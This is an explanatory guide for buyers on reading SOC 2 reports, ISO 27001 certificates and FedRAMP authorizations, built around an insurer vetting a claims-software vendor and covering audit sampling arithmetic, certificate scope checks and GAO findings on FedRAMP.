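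The vendor might also send claim notes to an outside AI company to be summarized, which would give another subcontractor access to medical details. If the description doesn't mention that company, the insurer should ask whether the vendor treats it as a subservice organization or as an ordinary supplier. The report may contain much less about an ordinary supplier. In its discussion of SOC 1 reports, EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* advises that online software and cloud systems often belong in the subservice group.

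A SOC 2 report also doesn't cover the time after its test period. Suppose the period ended on September 30 and the insurer reads the report on December 5. The auditor tested nothing from the 66 days in between. Vendors usually cover this gap with a "bridge letter", in which their managers state that they know of no important changes since the period ended. No auditor checks the letter, and it commonly covers no more than three months. CBIZ found that 15% of reports took over 100 days to come out, so some buyers need a bridge letter that covers more than three months on the day the report arrives.

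A report can also lose its value after a buyer has read it. According to EY, if an attack exposes a flaw in the controls, the audit firm may have to change its opinion, limit who can receive the report or withdraw it. So when the insurer asks for the bridge letter, it should also ask about recent incidents and whether the auditor still stands by the report.

### What 25 clean tests show

The table of tests lists each control, how the auditor tested it and what the auditor found. The auditor may ask staff about the control, watch them work, inspect records or repeat the procedure. Asking is the weakest of these, because an employee can describe a procedure that nobody follows. For an automated control, such as a login page that rejects short passwords, the auditor may test only one case, since the software should treat every case alike until someone changes the settings.

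When people carry out a control many times a year, the auditor usually tests a sample. If the control fails in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include no failure is:

*chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a control fails 5% of the time and the auditor tests a sample of 25 cases, the chance that the auditor finds no failures, and so reports no exceptions, is 0.95 to the 25th power, or about 28%.

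The formula can also give the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean sample, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. Setting the chance of 25 clean cases at 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. If the true failure rate were higher, 25 clean cases would turn up less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation, here 12%.

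| Sample size, with no failures | Chance of such a sample if the control fails 5% of the time | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 25 | 28% | 11% |
| 45 | 10% | 6% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |

The attestation standards require a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, but they set no minimum size and leave the number to the auditor's judgment. The AICPA's guide to audit sampling suggests testing two cases of a quarterly control, two to four of a monthly one and five to nine of a weekly one. For controls that operate daily or more often, many firms test 25 or more.

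An auditor who tests 25 cases and finds no failures can be roughly 90% confident that the control fails less than 9% of the time. That may be enough for an accountant who has other evidence about the same figures. A security buyer may need more, because an intruder can get in through one forgotten administrator account. To be 95% confident that a control fails less than 5% of the time, an auditor would have to test 59 cases without finding a failure. For a failure rate below 1%, the auditor would have to test 299.

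These calculations assume that the full list of cases is much longer than the sample. If only 30 people left the vendor all year and the auditor checked 25 of them without finding a problem, only five cases remain unchecked, and the result is much stronger than the table suggests. The calculations also assume that the list is complete. If the personnel department's list omits contractors, no sample drawn from it will include a contractor who kept access. CBIZ advises people who run a control to keep the query they used to produce a list of users, so that an auditor can check for omissions. An auditor who finds no failures doesn't have to report the sample size, so the insurer may have to ask for it.

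The same arithmetic is a reason not to penalize a vendor for every exception. Suppose a careful vendor has ten manual controls, each failing 1% of the time, and the auditor tests 25 cases of each. The chance of at least one failure among the 250 cases is about 92%. A clean report from a vendor with many manual controls could mean that the vendor is exceptionally reliable or that the auditor didn't test thoroughly. The AICPA has given its peer reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work.

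### Three former employees who kept their access

An exception is a case in which the auditor's test found that a control did not work as the vendor described. Suppose the claims vendor's control is to disable a departing employee's accounts within one business day. The auditor picked 25 of the 200 people who left during the period and found that three had kept their access, for 4, 11 and 63 days.

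EY surveyed more than 2,000 SOC reports that its clients' suppliers had provided for 2024 and 2025 audits and found that 40% of the exceptions in SOC 2 reports concerned access to systems. According to EY, one common cause is that HR doesn't tell IT when someone leaves.

Three failures in 25 is 12%, which would mean about 24 late removals among the 200 departures. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 31%, or 5 to 62 people. The reviewer should not assume that the three people the auditor found were the only ones.

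The auditor might still give an unqualified opinion if, for example, the vendor also reviews every account each quarter and that review caught the account that had stayed open for 63 days. The reviewer should find that second control in the table and check that it passed. Failures in such access reviews were the main reason for qualified opinions in CBIZ's 2024 study. Even a quarterly review that works can leave a former employee with access for almost three months.

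The next thing to read is the vendor's reply, which often appears at the end of the report in a section the auditor has not examined. "We have reminded managers of the policy" is a weak reply, because the managers presumably knew the policy already. A better reply would include the reason the accounts stayed open, what the vendor found when it checked the other 175 departures, and the date it fixed the cause.

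The insurer can then ask what the three people could have accessed. An open email account is less serious than an open account on the database of medical records. Most importantly, it can ask whether anyone used the accounts after the three left, which the vendor can answer from its login records. The reviewer should also check last year's report for the same exception, which would mean that the vendor's last fix failed.

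Suppose the vendor answers that it checked all 200 departures and found 22 late removals, that nobody logged in after leaving, and that the personnel system now closes accounts automatically. The insurer could reasonably sign, then check the same test in the next report. If the failure rate were still 12%, a new sample of 25 would have only about a 4% chance of containing no late removals, so finding none would be good evidence that the fix worked.

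Suppose the account that stayed open for 63 days belonged to a database administrator, and the vendor has no login records for it. The vendor then cannot know whether a former employee copied the insurer's data. An insurer that has not yet signed should wait until the vendor has investigated by other means. If it signs anyway, it could require the vendor to send proof of every account removal for the next six months.

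### What a clean report leaves untested

A SOC 2 auditor generally doesn't look for flaws in the vendor's source code. The auditor might pick 25 software changes and check that a second engineer approved each one before release. If the second engineer missed a bug that lets anyone download claims without logging in, the control still worked as the vendor described it. The auditor can also confirm that the vendor hired penetration testers and fixed what they found, but doesn't repeat their work.

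The auditor also doesn't examine most of the system's architecture. Many cloud vendors keep all their customers' records in one database and rely on the software to show each customer only its own. This design can be safe, but one coding mistake could expose the insurer's claims to a competitor. The auditor checks whether the vendor's controls meet the criteria, not whether another design would have been safer. The insurer should ask how the vendor separates its customers' data and request a summary of the latest penetration test.

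The auditor also doesn't test products outside the report's scope. State of AI (2026), an anonymous reference site, lists OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 as covering the service for software developers and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT. An employee who pastes a claim into a personal ChatGPT account is using a version not on that list.

If the claims tool uses AI to recommend whether to pay a claim, a clean report does not show that the recommendations are right. According to the same site, auditors check whether the vendor tested its AI for fairness, but not whether the results were fair, and the model's safety is out of scope. A vendor could test its model every month, get poor results every time and still pass if its control requires only the test.

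### The AICPA's draft criteria for 2027

In late October 2026, the AICPA proposed the first substantial rewrite of the Trust Services Criteria since 2017. The public can comment until January 15, 2027. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, said the revisions should make reports easier to use and help the criteria adapt to new technology (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The audit firm Schellman cautions that the draft criteria may change.

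The AICPA would keep the five categories but cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50, mostly by merging ones that overlap. Fitzgerald gives the counts:

| Category | Criteria now | In the draft | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 33 | 20 | Merges and renumbers overlapping criteria |
| Availability | 3 | 4 | Adds testing of resilience and recovery |
| Processing integrity | 5 | 5 | Adds points of focus on AI |
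| Confidentiality | 2 | 3 | Adds disposal of data |
| Privacy | 18 | 18 | Moves one criterion |

Fewer criteria would not necessarily mean less testing, since each vendor still decides how many controls to use. Some parts of the security category would also gain criteria. Change management, which covers how a vendor approves and tests changes to its systems, would go from one criterion to three.

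The AICPA has proposed moving the criterion on planning for business disruptions from security, which every vendor must include, to availability, which is optional. If the final text keeps this change, a vendor that chooses only security could get a clean report without the auditor considering that criterion. Buyers that depend on the service every day would then have more reason to insist that the report cover availability.

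The AICPA would add points of focus on AI to existing criteria rather than give AI its own category or criterion. They would cover topics such as AI oversight, model monitoring, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. Others would address data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and prompt manipulation, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to make it misbehave. Fitzgerald cites a count in which 17 of the 50 criteria include AI language, including 12 of the 20 for security.

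Points of focus are not mandatory, so a vendor with an AI product could get an unqualified opinion without addressing all of them. But auditors use them to plan their tests, so vendors should expect more questions. The AICPA is still developing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI. A buyer worried about prompt manipulation would still have to look in the table for a control against it and see how the auditor tested that control. Buyers who want more can look to a joint AI assurance offering that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced in October 2026.

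The draft would also change how vendors account for their suppliers. It adds a point of focus on outside components, which the AICPA defines broadly enough to include AI models, plug-ins and APIs. An engineer can add a free plug-in without signing a contract, so a supplier list drawn up from contracts may omit it. The draft would give auditors a clearer reason to ask about such plug-ins.

If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to examinations that begin on or after December 31, 2027, though vendors may adopt them earlier. Fitzgerald warns that audit firms may disagree about what "begin" means when a test period runs across that date. If it means the first day of the period, a vendor whose twelve-month period starts on December 1, 2027 could use the old criteria until the end of November 2028, and its customers might not see the report until January 2029. Buyers would then have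 to compare reports written under different criteria for a while. The criteria numbers would also differ, because access controls would move from series CC6 to CC5 and system operations would become CC6.

On November 17, 2026, the AICPA also asked for comments on a proposed update to the description criteria, as O'Bannon reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). The 2018 criteria, with the 2022 guidance, remain in force until the AICPA finishes the update. Vendors already have to describe the software and subservice organizations behind their service, so the description should already include any AI model that plays a large part in the service. The accounting firm KPMG lists system descriptions among the parts of a report that a vendor's use of AI may affect.

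A third proposal concerns how auditors work. In February 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board announced a draft revision of the attestation standards, which govern SOC 2 examinations and many others. The security firm Bright Defense thinks the revision could lead auditors to pay more attention to the quality and completeness of evidence. The insurer might then be more confident that the list of 200 departures left nobody out.

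## Checking an ISO 27001 certificate

The claims vendor may send the insurer an ISO 27001 certificate instead of a SOC 2 report, or along with one. The one-page certificate that the certification firm Bureau Veritas (2026) issued to IBM in July 2026 lists an address, the edition of the standard, one sentence on scope, several dates and a reference to a document called the Statement of Applicability. To learn much from such a certificate, a buyer has to know what the certifier looked at and then compare each line with the product it wants to buy.

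### What the standard requires

ISO 27001 is a management-system standard. It covers how an organization chooses its safeguards, runs them and corrects itself, but doesn't set a level of protection that a product must reach. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and ISO/IEC 42001, the later standard for AI, has the same structure.

| Clause | What the organization must do | Example at the claims vendor |
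|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify what affects its security and who has a stake in it, and set the scope | Record that insurers need medical data kept private |
| 5. Leadership | Have top managers adopt a policy and assign duties | Make one executive answerable for security |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and decide how to treat them | Rate the risk that a former employee keeps access |
| 7. Support | Provide money, skilled people and records | Train support workers to handle medical files |
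| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and reassess risks | Repeat the assessment after changing hosting companies |
| 9. Evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and report to top managers | Check a sample of departures each year |
| 10. Improvement | Fix failures and their causes | Connect the personnel system to the login system |

A small change in 2024 illustrates how these clauses work. ISO (2024) added a sentence to clause 4 requiring every organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. A vendor with servers on a flood plain would probably decide that it is, while one that rents capacity in several regions might decide that it isn't. The amendment doesn't require either vendor to move its servers, but auditors should object if an organization cannot show that it considered the question, according to IAF (2024), the international association of accreditation bodies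 at the time.

The organization has similar freedom in assessing risk. Suppose the vendor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for harm, multiplies the two, and accepts anything below 10. The risk that a former employee keeps access to medical records might score 3 × 5 = 15, so the vendor has to act. If it automates account removal and the likelihood drops to 1, the score falls to 5 and the vendor accepts the remaining risk. A competitor that accepts anything below 16 could accept the original score of 15 and do nothing. The standard requires both companies to set criteria and apply them consistently, but it doesn't prescribe a threshold or require numerical scores.

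After choosing its controls, the organization compares them with a reference list in Annex A of the standard to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, of which 37 are organizational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. The organization can leave some out and add others of its own. It records in its *Statement of Applicability* which controls it considers necessary and why, whether they are in place, and why it has excluded any of the 93.

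Many exclusions are reasonable. For example, a company that writes all its own software can exclude the control on outsourced development. But if the insurer knows that a contractor built the vendor's mobile app, the same exclusion suggests that the vendor either forgot the contractor or left the app out of scope.

### Two audits, then a visit every year

A company seeking certification must first audit itself. An outside certifier then audits the company in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and decides whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and inspects records to see whether people do what the documents describe.

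A failure to meet a requirement is called a *nonconformity*. It is major if it casts real doubt on whether the system works, for example if nobody has done a risk assessment. Three late account removals in an otherwise working process would more likely be minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must confirm that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan to correct a minor one. A company can therefore be certified with known minor problems still open, and a buyer won't see them on the certificate.

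The certificate usually lasts three years. The certifier does a surveillance audit, smaller than the original audit, at least once a year, and a fuller recertification audit before the three years end. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate before then, which is why IBM's expiry date is subject to the "continued satisfactory operation" of its system.

Audit time depends mainly on how many people work within the certificate's scope. ISO/IEC 27006, the standard for firms that certify against ISO 27001, has a table of starting figures. In the 2015 edition, which ISO has since revised, the figure for a company with 250 people in scope is 14 auditor-days for stages 1 and 2 together. The certifier can adjust this for complexity but can't cut it by more than 30%, so the minimum is just under 10 auditor-days. Each surveillance audit takes about a third of the initial time, and recertification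 takes about two-thirds.

*initial audit + two surveillance audits = 14 + 2 × (14 ÷ 3) ≈ 23 auditor-days*

Fourteen eight-hour days total 112 hours, or about 72 minutes for each of the 93 controls if the auditor spends no time on clauses 4 to 10. In practice, auditors examine some controls closely and others briefly.

A company that certifies only a 40-person department lowers its starting figure in the same table from 14 days to 8.5, and has fewer safeguards to build. Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, notes that companies often seek ISO 27001 for one part of the organization, such as the IT department or just the data center, while certificates for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, often cover the whole organization.

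### Reading the page line by line

The insurer can start with the name of the certifier and the mark of the body that accredited it. Accreditation is optional, so the insurer should look up the certifier on the accreditation body's website and confirm that its accreditation covers ISO 27001. A firm accredited only for quality management has not shown that it can audit security. On IBM's certificate, the accredited entity is Bureau Veritas's UK branch, although the local office is in Houston.

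The accreditation body should in turn belong to the international arrangement under which such bodies recognize one another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement until IAF ceased operations on January 1, 2026. A notice on IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) now directs readers to its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). The IAF mark on an older certificate is not a reason for suspicion.

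The next thing to check is the edition. According to O'Reilly, companies had until October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001:2013 is out of date. The buyer shouldn't expect a newer certificate to say "2024", because according to IAF, the 2024 climate amendment didn't change the standard's publication year and certifiers had no reason to reissue certificates for it.

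A certificate can have several dates, so they need a little care. IBM's previous cycle expired on November 29, 2024, and the current one began on December 6. A one-week gap is minor, but the insurer should ask about a gap of several months. The current cycle expires on November 29, 2027, though Bureau Veritas issued this version of the page in July 2026. The files on Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2025) page run from December 2025 to January 2027, even though the company's certifications last three years, probably because the certifier issued a new version partway through a cycle.

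The insurer can then check whether the certificate is still valid, which is easier in some countries than in others. IAF set up a free online database, CertSearch, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, told the certifiers it accredits that they had to upload their certificates to it (*Technical Bulletin*, 2024). DAkkS, its German counterpart, doesn't enforce the requirement to upload, and warns that uploading a client's data without written consent may break confidentiality requirements (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). It also classes ISO 27001 certificates as particularly sensitive.

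A British certificate that is missing from CertSearch therefore needs an explanation, but a missing German one proves very little. The insurer can ask the certifier directly, but it should first get the certificate's identification number from the vendor, because DAkkS allows certifiers and clients to agree that anyone who has the number has a legitimate reason to ask.

The scope is the most important line on the certificate. It should describe activities, and the certificate or its annex should list the sites where they take place. TÜV SÜD (2025) certified DIN, the German standards institute, only for developing, running and supporting digital platforms that manage standards, which is what a customer of those platforms needs. DigiCert sells the digital certificates that identify websites. *DigiCert wins ISO 27001 certification for security systems* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company's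 October 2026 ISO 27001 certificate covers issuing and managing them in 11 countries.

IBM's scope covers the company's worldwide development and operation of software and infrastructure, along with consulting, support, research and internal IT. Almost any IBM product could fit, so a buyer may still want written confirmation that the team behind a particular service follows the certified system. The broad scope also makes it harder to guess whether an auditor has ever visited that team.

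Finally, the insurer should ask for the Statement of Applicability, probably under a confidentiality agreement, and check that its version matches the one on the certificate. IBM's certificate refers to version 3.0, dated May 27, 2026. A statement with a different date may describe controls that the certifier hasn't seen.

### A valid certificate for the wrong part of the company

Suppose the claims vendor acquired its claims tool last year by buying a smaller company. The people who write and run the tool still work in the smaller company's office in another city, and the tool runs on rented servers. The vendor was certified before the purchase. Its salesperson truthfully tells the insurer that the company has ISO 27001 certification and attaches the certificate.

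| Line | What the insurer finds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Accredited for ISO 27001 | Acceptable |
| Edition | 2022 | Current |
| Expiry date | March 2028 | Still valid |
| Site | Head office only | The tool's developers work elsewhere |
| Scope | "Sales, consulting and corporate services" | The claims tool isn't mentioned |
| Statement of Applicability | Excludes secure coding because "units in scope write no software" | The tool is outside the scope |

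A reviewer who read only the first three lines would have approved the vendor. The certificate still has some value, because consultants at head office may handle the insurer's documents. But no certifier has checked how the other office writes code, who can open the claims database, or what happens to engineers' accounts when they leave.

The vendor may answer that its hosting company is also certified, but that certificate probably covers the data centers and the hosting company's own staff. It doesn't cover a programming mistake that lets one insurer read another's claims, so the insurer has two valid certificates but still no evidence about the people most likely to cause that kind of leak.

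The insurer could ask the vendor to add the claims tool to the certificate's scope, which the certifier can assess at the next surveillance audit. The contract should name the tool and include a deadline, because the vendor's existing certificate would satisfy a promise to "maintain ISO 27001 certification". Until the deadline, the insurer has to rely on other evidence, such as a SOC 2 report on the tool or the developers' answers to its own questions.

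### How much each document tells the buyer

An ISO 27001 auditor also examines records, and may pick the same 25 departures as a SOC 2 auditor, but the buyer sees less of the result. If three former employees kept their access, a SOC 2 reader can see the number and the vendor's reply, and decide whether to worry. An ISO 27001 auditor might record a minor nonconformity and accept a plan to fix it, and the insurer would receive the same one-page certificate as if all 25 accounts had been closed on time. The certifier keeps its audit report confidential, so the insurer has to ask the vendor for a copy, and the vendor can refuse.

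ISO 27001 requires more of the vendor in other ways. The vendor must look for its own failures, find their causes and report the results to its top managers, and the certifier returns each year to check whether it does. A well-run management system is supposed to keep leading to fixes, such as connecting the personnel system to the login system. A SOC 2 auditor also considers risk assessment and monitoring, but most of the report covers named controls during a past period.

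For a single purchase, the SOC 2 report is usually more useful because the insurer can check the controls that matter to it. The certificate is better for quickly checking many vendors. A company with 300 suppliers can't read a long report from each one every year, but it can compare the scope line on each certificate with its list of purchases and ask for more from the suppliers that hold sensitive data.

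### What the cloud supplements add

ISO and IEC also publish two supplements for cloud services. ISO/IEC 27017 gives providers and customers separate advice on applying existing controls in the cloud. Its 2015 edition also adds seven controls. One requires the provider and customer to agree on who is responsible for what, and another covers returning or deleting the customer's data when the contract ends. Others cover separating customers who share hardware, securing virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and letting customers monitor their own use of the service.

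ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data that a public cloud provider handles for a customer. Under it, the provider should use the data only as the customer instructs, and not for advertising without consent. It should also disclose its subcontractors and the countries where it stores the data, and tell the customer about a breach. For the insurer, these points matter more than many of the 93 general controls, because the tool will hold medical details.

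Neither supplement sets out a management system, so certifiers normally assess them as an extension of an ISO 27001 audit, with the same limits on scope. The insurer should check that the Statement of Applicability lists the extra controls. If a vendor advertises "ISO 27018" but neither its certificate nor its statement mentions it, the vendor may only mean that it has read the guidance and thinks it complies.

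### How many certificates there are

ISO publishes a yearly survey of certificates from accredited certifiers. The latest counted more than 3.28 million certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers, and included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The table below shows the figures for ISO 27001 up to the end of 2024. The 2018 row comes from Mirtsch, the 2020 and 2022 rows from ISO, and the last two rows from GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

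| End of year | Valid ISO 27001 certificates | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 31,910 | 59,934 |
| 2020 | 44,486 | 84,166 |
| 2022 | 71,549 | 120,128 |
| 2023 | 47,291 | 79,213 |
| 2024 | 96,709 | 179,877 |

The columns for certificates and sites are easy to mix up. Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, gives 85,000 certificates for 2020, but that is close to the number of sites and almost twice the number of certificates.

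The apparent doubling of ISO 27001 certificates in 2024 is mostly due to a change in how ISO counted them. O'Reilly explains that certifiers used to report their numbers voluntarily, but for 2024 ISO took the data from CertSearch. Counts for other standards also jumped that year, by 76% for ISO 9001 and 193% for the workplace-safety standard ISO 45001, and it is unlikely that so many companies adopted all three at once. In 2025, the ISO 9001 count rose only about 9%. The one-third drop in ISO 27001 certificates in 2023 is probably also a counting error. Growth from 2022 to 2024 was about 35%, which is more believable, though the surveys for those two years also used different methods.

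China had 33,359 ISO 27001 certificates in 2024, more than a third of the total, while the US had 4,260. The low US figure fits American buyers' preference for SOC 2.

### Why German organizations certify, and why most don't

Many organizations use ISO 27001 without getting a certificate. Mirtsch analyzed responses from 180 organizations to a survey launched in Germany in autumn 2019. Of these, 53 had adopted the standard, but only 20 of the adopters (38%) were certified. Among ISO 9001 adopters, 87% were certified. Three-quarters of the uncertified ISO 27001 users had no plans to get certified soon.

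Certified organizations rated legal compliance as their strongest motive, at an average of 4.4 out of 5. They gave employees' security awareness 4.1, the risk of breaches 3.9, customer requirements 3.3 and marketing 2.9. In the larger German survey discussed earlier, technology companies put customer demand first. The difference may come from the samples, since only 15% of the adopters in this survey were in information and communications technology, and many participants were recruited through a chemical industry association. German law also requires energy providers to submit certificates to the authorities.

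Certified and uncertified users differed most clearly in the commercial benefits they reported. Certified organizations rated the improvement in their reputation at 3.4, against 2.5 for the others, and higher sales at 2.8, against 1.8. The uncertified group gave better security a higher rating, 4.2 against 3.7, though this gap could easily be due to chance. These ratings are consistent with the safeguards improving security and the certificate mainly helping an organization prove it to others. The evidence is thin, however, because no more than 15 certified organizations answered any one of these questions, the sample was not representative, and most respondents were quality managers.

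Among 64 organizations that knew about the standard but didn't plan to adopt it, the most common reason, given by 42%, was that customers didn't ask for it. The lack of a legal requirement was cited by 30%, and 19% thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Large buyers can change this quickly. Netflix asks companies that do post-production work on its films and series to be certified, according to Podrecca.

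Customers had even less influence on the choice of certifier. The certified organizations in Mirtsch's survey rated accreditation the most important criterion, at 3.9, and low fees at 3.2. Customer requests averaged 1.4, and 11 of the 12 or 13 organizations that answered gave them the lowest possible score.

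## Using a FedRAMP authorization

Suppose the claims vendor also wants to sell its tool to a federal agency that pays medical claims. The agency may learn something from the vendor's SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate, but neither is enough to let it put federal records in the tool. The vendor normally has to go through FedRAMP first.

FedRAMP exists so that agencies can share one assessment of a service instead of each doing its own. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, states that 24 major agencies had used FedRAMP authorizations 1,478 times by April 2023, when there were 300 authorized services. That is about five uses per service. On that average, roughly four out of five agency decisions could start from work already done for someone else.

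### The law behind the requirement

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes each agency responsible for protecting its information, including information on contractor-run systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to authorize a system before they use it. The 2011 memo that created FedRAMP built on these duties. Agencies had until June 2014 to start using the program for all cloud services, except private clouds that served a single organization from inside federal buildings.

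FedRAMP had no statute of its own until December 2022, when Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act. An agency must now check whether a service already has an authorization before starting a new one, and must reuse existing assessments as far as practical. Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023) explains that the Act also created a "presumption of adequacy", meaning an agency should treat the existing assessment as good enough.

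According to FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3613*, the presumption doesn't change an agency's duties under FISMA, and the agency's head can require more security where there is a demonstrable need. A law enforcement agency could therefore accept the shared assessment of the claims tool and still require extra protection for informants' names.

OMB's *FedRAMP Policy Memo* (M-24-15) replaced the 2011 memo in July 2024. It directs agencies to use FedRAMP when they authorize cloud services and to write its security requirements into their contracts. This makes an authorization very valuable to a vendor, because an agency that wants the product can review the existing file and decide. Without one, the agency has to help get the product through the program or wait. The demand extends to private companies because, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon requires the cloud products its contractors use to meet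 FedRAMP standards.

The Act expires on December 23, 2027, five years after it became law. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia argues for renewing it in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*. If Congress does nothing, OMB could probably keep the program going by memo, as it did for 11 years, but agencies would no longer be legally required to presume that a shared assessment is adequate.

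### The traditional route

The older route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the federal catalog of controls. The vendor first rates the harm that would result from losing the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the service's data. Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings becomes the service's impact level. An outage of the claims tool might do limited harm, but a leak of medical records would do serious harm, so the tool is at least moderate. Moderate services made up about 76% of the uses that GAO counted in 2023.

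The level determines which controls the vendor must have from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Rev5 lists have 156 controls for low-impact services, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 let vendors set their own deadlines for fixing software flaws, but the traditional FedRAMP rules allow 30 days for a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

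The vendor then needs a sponsor, an agency willing to be the first to authorize the service. The vendor also writes a system security plan, which describes how it meets each control and can run to hundreds of pages. An outside assessor plans tests with the agency's input, carries them out and reports the results.

Suppose the assessor finds that the same three former employees kept their access. The assessor records the failure in the assessment report, and the vendor adds it, with a date for fixing it, to a list of unfixed weaknesses called a plan of action and milestones. The agency sees both documents.

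A senior agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and signs an "authority to operate" if they do. FedRAMP staff review the package, the vendor fixes any problems they find, and the service appears as authorized in a public catalog, the FedRAMP Marketplace.

A second agency can use the same package, but one of its own officials must still sign. That official might refuse because the second agency holds more sensitive records, or because an unfixed weakness matters more there. The agency must also handle its own share of the security work, such as removing former employees from the tool. It can't use FedRAMP's approval as an excuse if something goes wrong.

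After authorization, the vendor sends its customers monthly scan results and an updated list of weaknesses, and an assessor tests a set of core controls again each year. Agencies are supposed to read this material. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) checked two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that continuous monitoring was complete for only three of the eight. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the provider's reports for one system. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provided no evidence that it collected or reviewed activity logs for either of its systems. GAO warns against generalizing from such a small sample. But monthly reports do little good if agencies don't read them, and a vendor may have no way of knowing whether they do.

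### What GAO found about cost, delay and quality

Nobody knows what a FedRAMP authorization usually costs. For the 2024 report, GAO asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers about their costs, and most of the answers were estimates. Nearly all the agencies' figures for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000, though a few were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000. VA put its average cost at about $380,000 per service for 27 services, or more than $10 million over three years.

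Eight providers reported authorization costs totaling $12.4 million, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million each. The figures vary partly because providers counted different things. One reported $367,000 for the assessor's fee alone, while a small business reported $3 million, which also covered staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. The $3 million figure is the better guide for a company starting from scratch. The average was about $1.55 million, so a vendor that keeps 20% of its federal sales as profit would need about $7.75 million in federal sales to recover that cost.

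Providers also reported hearing from agencies that wanted to use a service but didn't want the expense of sponsoring it. Each agency does better if another goes first, because the first pays for the full review and the rest reuse it. Five of the six agencies said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service.

The delays had several causes. VA complained that providers were slow to answer questions, while one provider waited several months for an update from the board that at the time ran a separate route requiring no sponsor. Two providers said that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently, which could raise the cost considerably. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that its final review alone had been taking more than a year, and at times nearly two. A new service could expect the whole process to take two to three years, provided it could find a sponsor.

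Approval was also slow for changes to services that were already authorized. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the program in 2023 that a significant change could take 4 to 12 months to approve. Some vendors responded by keeping a separate government edition, which FedRAMP described as often less effective and more expensive than the commercial one. Slow approval can harm security as well as sales if it delays a better safeguard.

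This delay did not guarantee a careful review. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined ten authorization packages at four agencies. At three, some security plans lacked required information about how controls worked, and some assessment reports didn't properly summarize the test results. One of the three was the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. All four agencies had gaps in their lists of unfixed weaknesses. Officials blamed some shortcomings on unclear guidance, and the Environmental Protection Agency generally disagreed with the findings.

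An incomplete package is a bigger problem under FedRAMP than in a single company's purchase, because later agencies are supposed to presume the package is adequate. If five agencies rely on one weak test report, its weaknesses affect all five.

In the 2019 survey, 15 of 24 agencies said they sometimes bypassed the program. One had 90 cloud services without a FedRAMP authorization, and the other 14 had 157 between them. By late 2022, only nine agencies reported using such services, but OMB had not made sure that agencies' reports were complete. Still, almost half of the 24 agencies said in 2019 that the program had made their data more secure.

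### What FedRAMP 20x changes

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign meant to replace most of the written plan with evidence that software collects. The vendor no longer needs a sponsor, because the FedRAMP office can certify a service itself. Instead of the full list of controls, the vendor has to meet a shorter list of *Key Security Indicators*, which describe results a secure service should achieve.

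The vendor keeps its evidence in a "trust center", a website that agencies can request access to. For the first pilot, FedRAMP required this site to include the authorization package, a list of covered services, monitoring reports, and sections for unfixed weaknesses and incident reports.

Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes*, written before the final rules came out, counts 51 indicators for services formerly classed as low-impact and 56 for those classed as moderate. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 156 and 323 controls, because one indicator can cover several controls.

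One indicator calls for a second login step that a fake website can't easily capture, such as a physical security key. Under the traditional route, the claims vendor would have stated in its plan that all employees log in with security keys. The assessor would have interviewed an administrator, inspected the settings, checked some accounts and saved screenshots. Unless something prompted an earlier check, an assessor would not have checked again for a year.

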